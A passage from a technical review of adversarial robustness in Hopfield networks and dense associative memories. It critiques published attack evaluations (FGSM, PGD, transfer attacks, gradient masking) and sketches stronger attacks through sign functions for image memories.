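In two of the four cases, the network failed half the time at an attack size within the theorem's safe limit. Gaikwad describes the theory as conservative, but bases that comparison on a different formula, which uses the measured similarity between patterns and gives limits of 6% to 13%. The separation assumption is also doubtful in these tests. In the networks of 500 neurons, the most similar patterns had overlaps of at least 0.22, which would require a $\gamma$ of at least 0.61 if the target were one of them.

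The transition from success to failure was sharp. With 500 neurons and 1,250 patterns, every trial succeeded when the adversary flipped 12% of the bits per round, and every trial failed at 19%.

Two adversaries gave the same thresholds. The stronger one flipped the correct neurons whose inputs supported them least, while the weaker one chose at random among vulnerable neurons. Gaikwad infers that the edge of the basin sets the limit, whatever the adversary's strategy. Consistent with this, 20% initial errors and a 16% attack total 36%, close to the 40% random errors at which recall failed half the time under the same relative load.

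But neither adversary deliberately aimed at a rival pattern. From an overlap of 0.6, flipping 15% of the bits to match an unrelated rival brings both overlaps to about 0.3, so flipping slightly more should be enough for the rival to capture the state in one round. Fewer flips would be needed if the rival resembled the target. The agreement between the two adversaries is therefore weak evidence that strategy doesn't matter.

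Similarity between patterns impaired recall much more than the number of patterns did. With 500 neurons and 20% random errors, recall succeeded every time with up to 12,500 random patterns. Gaikwad then made a third of the patterns partly alike by copying about a quarter of their entries from one pattern. Recall succeeded in 98% of trials with 500 such patterns, 74% with 1,000, 2% with 2,000 and none with 2,500.

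On black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, recall almost always worked with ten stored images and almost never worked with 1,000. With 100 images, it succeeded 53% of the time at both 10% and 30% corruption, which suggests that many stored images weren't stable even without corruption.

On MNIST, recall succeeded every time, even with 1,000 digits and 45% of the pixels corrupted. However, converting the images to two pixel values had made the digits almost identical. Their average overlap was 0.998, which means two typical digits agreed in 99.9% of their pixels. Because the experiment counted 95% agreement as success, a network that retrieved the wrong digit would also have passed.

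### What has to stay fixed when the order changes

Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, offer evidence about the order that doesn't depend on a lower bound. For large networks with many random patterns, they found that recall comes to rest where the overlap $m$ with the target satisfies

$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m^{\,n-1}}{\sqrt{2v}}\right).$$

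Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 for positive inputs, and $v$ is the variance of the interference from the other patterns. For order 3 and above, the equation has two positive solutions if the interference is weak enough. The larger is the overlap at which recall settles, and the smaller is the edge of the basin. A state that starts below this edge drifts to zero overlap with the pattern and never retrieves it.

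Solving the equation at $v=0.1$ shows that the basin shrinks as the order rises. The network can repair random errors in about 29% of the bits at order 3, 16% at order 4, 10% at order 5 and less than 3% at order 10. But retrieval near the storage limit becomes more accurate. At the strongest interference that still permits recall, about 7.5% of the bits remain wrong at order 3 and 1% at order 10.

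This comparison holds the interference fixed, so it stores far more patterns at the higher orders. The result reverses if the number of patterns is fixed. In a network of a thousand neurons, moving from order 3 to order 4 cuts the variance by a factor of hundreds, so the basin for random errors grows. This second comparison is closer to Krotov and Hopfield's, which used 2,000 memories at every order, although their memories were learned rather than random.

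The theories also differ on whether storing more memories protects a network, because the extra memories represent different things. They make the network harder to attack in Thériault and Tantari's model, where the student stores more examples of the right answer, but easier to attack in Gaikwad's, where the network stores more patterns that compete with it.

In a digit classifier, another prototype of a 4 supports the correct label for images of 4s but adds a rival for images of 9s. Whether it helps overall depends on where it lies relative to both digits, which neither theory includes.

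Both theories also start from a corrupted copy of a known pattern, whereas a test digit is a new image. The thresholds of a third or a sixth of the bits therefore can't be converted into a safe perturbation size for an image.

One could test these theories by training classifiers of the same order with different numbers of memories and measuring the smallest perturbation that changes each predicted label. If pooling protects networks in the feature regime, low-order networks with more memories should withstand larger perturbations. At high order, similarity between prototypes of different digits should predict robustness better than the number of memories does.

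## 2025–2026: direct attacks on recurrent Hopfield networks

The theories of corrupted recall concern stored patterns, so they don't establish how well a recurrent classifier withstands gradient-based attacks. In *Dynamics of modern Hopfield networks* (2026), Bogakovskaya, Fanaskov and Oseledets tested this on modern Hopfield networks using projected gradient ascent on the loss, the attack usually called PGD. Some of the architectures were more robust than multilayer perceptrons, but others were not. The abstract gives no data sets, perturbation budgets, step counts or accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Still, the mixed result suggests that a Hopfield-type energy is not enough by itself to make a classifier robust.

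Even the robust networks had basins of attraction with a much more complex overall structure than the perceptrons' decision boundaries. Complex basins are compatible with robustness because robustness depends on the distance from an image to the nearest part of another basin, and much of the complexity may lie in regions that contain no realistic images.

Complex basins make the results of a gradient attack harder to trust, though. A thin strip of another basin might lie 0.05 from an image, while the loss rises most steeply in a different direction, towards a border 0.3 away. With a budget of 0.1, the attack would miss the strip, and the image would wrongly count as robust. Running the attack from many random starting points, or using an attack without gradients, would show how often this happens.

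### Bounded and rectified activations

Bogakovskaya and colleagues found that the activation function changes how these networks store a class. With a bounded activation, the state moves in a nearly straight line and settles on a memory vector specific to one class. Its path resembles mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly replaces a point with a weighted average of the data around it. The softmax update also performs mean shift when all memories have equal length, because $e^{\beta\,\xi\cdot s}$ is then proportional to $e^{-\beta\|\xi-s\|^2/2}$, a weight that falls with distance. With a rectified activation, the dynamics are unstable, and the direction of the state vector encodes the memory.

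A single neuron is enough to show the difference. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Associative Memory and Dead Neurons*, write the dynamics of a general associative memory as

$$\dot y=W g(y)-y+b,$$

where $y$ is the state, $W$ the weights, $b$ a bias and $g$ the activation function. Take one neuron with a weight of 2.

If $g$ is tanh and the bias is 0, the neuron settles at about +1.9 or −1.9, and the border between the two basins is at 0. Near either resting point, a small change in the state shrinks like $e^{-0.83t}$. After 10 units of time, about 1/4,000 of it remains. After about 125 units, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient through the whole settling process vanishes.

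If $g$ is a ReLU and the bias is −1, then $\dot y=y-1$ for positive states. The border is now at 1, and the distance from it grows like $e^t$. A neuron that starts at 1.1 reaches about 2,200 after 10 units of time and keeps growing. In a larger network of this kind, only the ratios between neuron states can converge, so the information is in the direction of the state. A softmax over such large numbers would saturate.

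A neuron that starts at 0.9 drops below zero after about 2.3 units of time. From then on its output is exactly zero, and so is the output's derivative with respect to the starting state. A gradient-based attack on the output would therefore have no gradient to follow, even though the starting state is only 0.1 from the border.

### Dead neurons and flat energy

Fanaskov and Oseledets call a neuron dead when its output no longer reveals its input. Formally, the activation has $k$ dead neurons at a state $y$ if there is a matrix $V$ with $k$ columns such that

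$$g(y+Vc)=g(y)\quad\text{for every } c \text{ with no negative entries.}$$

A ReLU neuron is dead whenever its input is negative. A sigmoid neuron is effectively dead once its input is so large that the computer can't distinguish its output from 1. Softmax counts too, because adding the same number to every input leaves its output unchanged.

The usual energy for these dynamics is

$$E(y)=(y-b)^{\mathsf T}g(y)-L(y)-\tfrac12\,g(y)^{\mathsf T}W g(y),$$

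where $L$ is a function whose gradient is $g$. Fanaskov and Oseledets proved that this energy is constant over the whole region $y+Vc$, which stretches to infinity. For the single ReLU neuron, the energy is $y-y^2/2$ when $y$ is positive and 0 everywhere else. The neuron comes to rest at −1, but the energy is the same at −0.1, −1 and −100. Changing the bias to −2 moves the resting point to −2 without changing the energy of any negative state.

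This rules out measuring robustness by the energy an attacker would have to add to push the state out of its basin. In the one-neuron example, the energy barrier is 0.5 from every negative state, but the distance to the basin's border is 1.1 from a state of −0.1 and 101 from a state of −100.

A resting state can be stable even where the energy is flat. The living neurons determine the final values of the dead ones, which approach those values exponentially from any starting point in the flat region. Fanaskov and Oseledets conclude that if a stable resting state touches a flat region, the whole region belongs to its basin. A perturbation that stays inside the region is therefore harmless, and a zero gradient there is correct. But a state near the edge is vulnerable, because a slightly larger perturbation revives a dead neuron. The gradient is zero there too, so it can't be used to tell vulnerable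 states from safe ones.

Fanaskov and Oseledets also propose slightly altered dynamics with a family of energies that have no such flat regions. This change would make basins easier to analyse but wouldn't by itself move their borders away from real images.

### Layers as steps down an energy

A recurrent network can give an answer before it settles. *Deep Neural Networks as Finite-Step Hopfield Dynamics* (2026) treats each layer of an ordinary deep network as one gradient step down a Hopfield-style energy, and studies how a small perturbation grows over a fixed number of steps. When all layers share the same weights, the growth depends on the norm of the Jacobian. If each step multiplies the perturbation by at most 1.1, ten steps multiply it by at most 2.6, while a limit of 0.9 per step leaves at most 35% of it after ten steps.

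The paper adds a training penalty based on a quantile of the Jacobian to suppress steps that expand perturbations. On MNIST, this improved robustness to "additive perturbations" without lowering clean accuracy. The abstract doesn't specify whether these perturbations were random or adversarial. If they were random, the result has little bearing on attacks.

A small Jacobian doesn't guarantee a large margin, either. Dividing all of a classifier's outputs by ten makes its Jacobian ten times smaller and leaves every label unchanged. The penalty helps only if training keeps the classes equally far apart while reducing how much perturbations change the outputs.

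Another result casts doubt on whether robustness requires settling. Mansingh and colleagues had expected their networks to be naturally robust because feedback gives them attractors. *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models* (2025) reports in its title that feedforward networks can match the robustness of these Hopfield-like models through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A distilled network has no attractors when it classifies an image. If it is equally robust, its robustness must come from the function that the original network learned, which a network can compute without the feedback that produced it.

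### Restricted Hopfield networks

Ci Lin, Tet Yeap and Iluju Kiringa at the University of Ottawa report the most detailed error figures for recurrent memories under attack. Their networks are based on the design in *Implementation of an Associative Memory using a Restricted Hopfield Network*, which Yeap published in 2021. Visible neurons hold the pattern, hidden neurons help store it, and connections run only between the two layers. Later versions have several hidden layers. To recall a pattern, the network passes a damaged copy up through the layers and back down through the same weights, repeating this until the pattern stops changing.

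Restricted Hopfield networks aren't dense associative memories, because their hidden neurons use tanh. If a hidden neuron responds instantly to an overlap $o$ with its weights, it contributes $-\log\cosh(o)$ to the energy. This behaves like $-o^2/2$ for small overlaps and only like $-|o|$ for large ones, so it is never steeper than the classical square. Good results for these networks therefore can't support the claim that steepness gives robustness. If anything, they suggest that robustness might have another source.

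Lin, Yeap, Kiringa and Biwei Zhang made the claim of adversarial robustness in a 2025 conference paper, *Restricted Hopfield Networks are Resilient to Adversarial Perturbations*. The group's 2026 paper on a memory for photographs cites it for "strong resistance to adversarial attack" but repeats none of its measurements. The figures below come from two related designs, the memory for photographs and another for pairs of patterns.

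### Training by rotation

Instead of gradient descent, the group uses subspace rotation. Let $Y$ hold the target patterns and $\hat Y$ the network's current outputs. The method looks for the rotation $Q$ (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect) that brings the outputs closest to the targets:

$$\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\|Y-\hat YQ\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Since a rotation preserves lengths, squaring gives

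$$\|Y-\hat YQ\|_F^2=\|Y\|_F^2+\|\hat Y\|_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}\big(Q^{\mathsf T}\hat Y^{\mathsf T}Y\big).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. If $\hat Y^{\mathsf T}Y=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is a singular value decomposition, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ diagonal with no negative entries, the best choice is $Q=UV^{\mathsf T}$. The algorithm computes such a rotation for each layer and multiplies it into the weights. It has no learning rate, and weights that start orthogonal stay orthogonal.

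The proof shows how best to rotate the outputs, but the algorithm rotates the weights, which come before a nonlinear activation. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a training step improves recall.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026), in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, argue that orthogonal weights also protect against attacks. They model one round of retrieval as $F(x)=\phi(WW^{\mathsf T}x)$, where the columns of $W$ are orthogonal and of length 1 and the activation $\phi$ never increases distances. For any perturbation $\delta$, it follows that

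$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2,$$

and the same bound holds after any number of rounds. The proof is short. Multiplying by $WW^{\mathsf T}$ projects a vector onto a subspace, which can't lengthen it, and $\phi$ can't lengthen it either.

The bound is correct, but a network that satisfied it everywhere couldn't work as a memory. Suppose two stored patterns were resting states. A round of retrieval couldn't move their midpoint further from either pattern, and no other point is as close to both, so the midpoint would also be a resting state. The same holds for every other point on the line segment between the patterns, so the network would have no separate basins and would correct no errors along that segment. With tanh, the activation used in the paper, each round shrinks every nonzero pattern, so the only resting state is zero.

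An associative memory that works must enlarge some differences near its basin borders, as the softmax update does near a tie. The 2026 network does this when it rounds part of its internal code to ±1. Entries of 0.01 and −0.01 become 1 and −1, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 2.

Lin and colleagues add that a small subspace filters out noise. If the subspace has $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, the projection keeps on average a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of random noise, so with 100 of 1,000 dimensions it removes 90%. An attacker who knows $W$ can put the whole perturbation inside the subspace, where the projection removes none of it.

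### Attacks on pairs of patterns

A bidirectional associative memory stores pairs of patterns and recalls either one from the other. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *Robust Bidirectional Associative Memory via Regularization Inspired by the Subspace Rotation Algorithm*, trained such memories on black-and-white patterns with pixels of ±1. In the first test, the network learned to associate 20 MNIST digits with 20 others. It failed under FGSM at a budget of 0.2 when trained with ordinary backpropagation, but recalled the right partners at a budget of 0.9 after rotation training.

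Even an attack budget of 0.9 can't change the sign of a pixel that starts at ±1, because a pixel of +1 falls to 0.1 at worst. Rounding each pixel back to ±1 would restore the original exactly after any such attack, so this simple step would do as well as the memory. The test is stronger evidence that backpropagation produced a very fragile network than that rotation produced a robust one.

Later tests used larger changes and pairs of Chinese characters, one in regular script and one in the older seal script. Besides rotation, Lin and colleagues tried backpropagation with two extra penalties. The first keeps the weights close to orthogonal. The second is

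$$\lambda\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $\theta$ is the angle between a stored pattern and the gradient of the loss with respect to that pattern. It is zero when the gradient points exactly along the pattern.

The table gives mean squared errors for 100 pairs, where the attacker alters the first pattern and the network has to recall the second. If the outputs are ±1, an output error of 2 means half the pixels are wrong, which is no better than guessing. BIM is iterated FGSM, and FFGSM is FGSM from a random starting point.

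| Attack | Rotation: change to input | Rotation: output error | Both penalties: change to input | Both penalties: output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFGSM | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| FGSM | 1.21 | 2.06 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| BIM | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| PGD | 0.89 | 1.65 | 0.78 | 1.26 |

Rotation training alone failed under three of the four attacks. With both penalties, the network appeared perfectly robust under FGSM but failed under PGD, even though PGD changed the input less. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness.

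The alignment penalty may explain the perfect score. Suppose the gradient at a stored pattern $X$ points exactly along $X$. Since $X$ contains only ±1, the sign of the gradient is $X$ itself, and FGSM produces

$$X+\varepsilon X=(1+\varepsilon)X.$$

This is the same pattern with more contrast. In the networks trained with both penalties on 50 pairs, the cosine was 0.99, so the gradient must agree in sign with the pattern in at least 98% of the pixels. Training has therefore steered the attack towards a harmless change, which is a form of gradient masking. PGD can find a harmful change because it starts from a random point, where the gradient may differ.

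That can't be the full explanation. Rotation-trained networks had a cosine of −0.96 for one of the two patterns, so by the same arithmetic FGSM should produce a faint negative of that pattern. But at 50 pairs, these networks still recalled its partner perfectly. The attack may have used a different loss from the one in the penalty.

PGD may have been weaker than it looks. For one set of illustrations, the paper lists a budget of 0.8, a step size of 2 and 20 steps. A step of 2 is larger than the entire allowed range of −0.8 to 0.8, so each step pushes every pixel to the maximum change in one direction or the other, and the attack can't make finer adjustments. The paper also gives the attack formulas without specifying how many rounds of retrieval the gradients cover.

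The comparison of memory sizes is even harder to interpret. At 50 pairs and an FGSM change of 1.21, the rotation-trained network's output error is zero in one table and 1.23 in another. The second table gives almost the same figures for 50, 100 and 200 pairs, but the networks for 200 pairs had five layers instead of three, so the table can't show how robustness depends on the number of memories.

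Lin and colleagues acknowledge that existing gradient attacks may not suit a recurrent memory, and say they want to develop attacks designed for one. That would be the right next step, because the low errors so far were measured only against generic attacks.

### Stored photographs

The 2026 design adds a convolutional encoder so that the memory can handle photographs. The encoder turns an image into a vector $z$, and a sign function converts $z$ to a code of ±1 values. A restricted Hopfield network with tanh neurons then repairs the code, and a decoder that reuses the encoder's weights turns it back into an image. This process repeats until the image stops changing. The encoder and decoder are trained first, and the restricted Hopfield network is then trained by subspace rotation.

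Lin and colleagues stored 50 to 500 images from STL, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, and compared the new network with a predictive coding network and a modern Hopfield network with the softmax update. In the predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and retrieval reduces the prediction errors.

The new network did best against ordinary damage. With 250 stored photographs and 80 of the 96 columns hidden, it could complete images where the other two failed. It also recovered photographs under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.1, even though pixel values range only from −1 to +1.

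The adversarial tests allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.6, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean squared error of the retrieved image under four of the eight attacks, with 50 and 100 stored photographs. DI-FGSM is an iterated attack that randomly transforms the image at each step, which usually helps the adversarial image transfer to other models.

| Attack | Modern Hopfield, 50 / 100 | Predictive coding, 50 / 100 | Convolutional restricted Hopfield, 50 / 100 |
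|---|---|---|---|
| FFGSM | 0.056 / 0.062 | 0.079 / 0.082 | 0.0002 / 0.0005 |
| FGSM | 0.124 / 0.096 | 0.117 / 0.112 | 0.034 / 0.005 |
| PGD | 0.116 / 0.125 | 0.125 / 0.130 | 0.021 / 0.006 |
| DI-FGSM | 0.163 / 0.174 | 0.151 / 0.158 | 0.045 / 0.021 |

The differences were large and, over five training runs, statistically significant for every attack. With 250 photographs, the new network's error also stayed almost flat over a wide range of budgets before rising.

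However, none of the attacks used the gradients of the networks under test, so none differentiated through the sign function or the rounds of retrieval. Lin and colleagues made all the adversarial images on a separate convolutional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and gave the same images to all three memories. These are transfer attacks, like the 2017 experiments between networks of different orders. Their stated reason is that direct gradient attacks are "less stable" on recurrent, energy-based networks. The paper reports no gradient-free attack.

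The new network's encoder and decoder have a similar structure to the autoencoder, so the choice of autoencoder didn't necessarily favor the new network. But the paper doesn't report how much the images damaged the autoencoder's performance, so a reader can't tell how strong they were. The images were also designed to attack an autoencoder, not to make a memory return a particular wrong photograph.

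An aimed attack at this budget should cause severe errors. Suppose two stored photographs differ by 0.7 in every pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.35, well within the budget of 0.6, turns either photograph into the same midpoint image, and no deterministic memory can recover the right original in both cases. The argument holds for any two photographs that differ by at most 1.2 in every pixel. It may not cover photographs with greater contrast, but the weak attack probably still explains much of why the errors in the table are so low.

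The same two photographs also raise questions about the modern Hopfield network. With normalised memories and a high inverse temperature, such a network should return the nearest stored image. For two images that differ by $d$ in each of $N$ pixels, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has to exceed

$$\frac{d\sqrt N}{2\sigma}$$

standard deviations to make the wrong one nearer. With $d=0.7$, $N=9{,}216$ and $\sigma=2.1$, that is 16 standard deviations, which in practice never happens. Lin and colleagues' modern Hopfield network already failed at $\sigma=1.1$. It had learned its weights through a standard Hopfield-layer package, so the failure probably reflects its training or settings more than a limit of softmax retrieval. A plain nearest-image search would have been a useful additional baseline.

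Average reconstruction error also doesn't distinguish a few completely wrong photographs from slight blurring in all of them. If a completely wrong photograph gives an error of 0.5 and a perfect one gives zero, an average of 0.034 over 50 photographs could mean that three or four were completely wrong. A memory that slightly blurred every photograph could have a higher error, such as 0.12, without returning a wrong one. The new network may have had a few large failures, since its error under PGD with 50 photographs was 0.021 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Counting the correctly recalled photographs would show whether it did.

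Even that count wouldn't be classification accuracy, because every test starts from a stored photograph.

### Which part does the work

Lin and colleagues tested what the restricted Hopfield network contributed by removing it and keeping the encoder, sign function and decoder. With 50 photographs and moderate Gaussian noise, the error was 0.0002 with or without it. With 500 photographs, the error was 0.11 for the full network and 0.31 without the Hopfield part. When 50 columns were hidden instead, the Hopfield part helped at every memory size.

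This is good evidence that recurrent retrieval repairs ordinary damage, especially when the memory holds many images. But the comparison included no adversarial images, and the table of attacks covers only memories of 50 and 100 photographs, where the encoder and decoder alone handled noise almost as well as the full system. The attack results could therefore come mostly from the encoder and the sign function. Placing a modern Hopfield network behind the same encoder and sign function would help separate their effect from that of the recurrent network.

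### How to attack through a sign function

A naive white-box attack would fail on the sign function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. FGSM would return the image unchanged, as it did with saturated networks.

The function could increase or decrease robustness. If an encoder output is 3, a change of 0.5 doesn't affect its sign, so the function removes the perturbation completely, but the same change can flip the sign of an output of 0.1 and turn a small perturbation into a large one. The overall effect depends on how many outputs are close to zero and how easily an attacker can change them, and the paper reports neither.

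As with a saturated softmax, the remedy is to aim at the numbers that enter the function. Let $t$ be the ±1 code of a different stored photograph, and let $z_j(x)$ be the encoder's outputs for an image $x$. The attacker looks for an image within the budget that minimises

$$\sum_j\max\big(0,\;\kappa-t_j\,z_j(x)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small safety margin. Each term is zero once that output has the sign of the target code and clears the margin. Once enough of the code matches the wrong photograph, retrieval should finish the job, which a run of the unmodified network would confirm.

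An attacker can also target the final picture directly by keeping the sign function when computing the output but replacing its derivative with that of a smooth function, such as a gentle tanh, when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this substitution in 2018 and used it against several defences with rounding or other steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker should again compute the gradient through fewer rounds of retrieval than the test uses.

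A decision-based attack is even simpler. It would start from stored photograph B and move towards photograph A, giving an upper bound on the perturbation needed to make the network mistake A for B. It would work equally well on all three memories in the comparison, and a memory of 50 photographs has only 2,450 ordered pairs to try.
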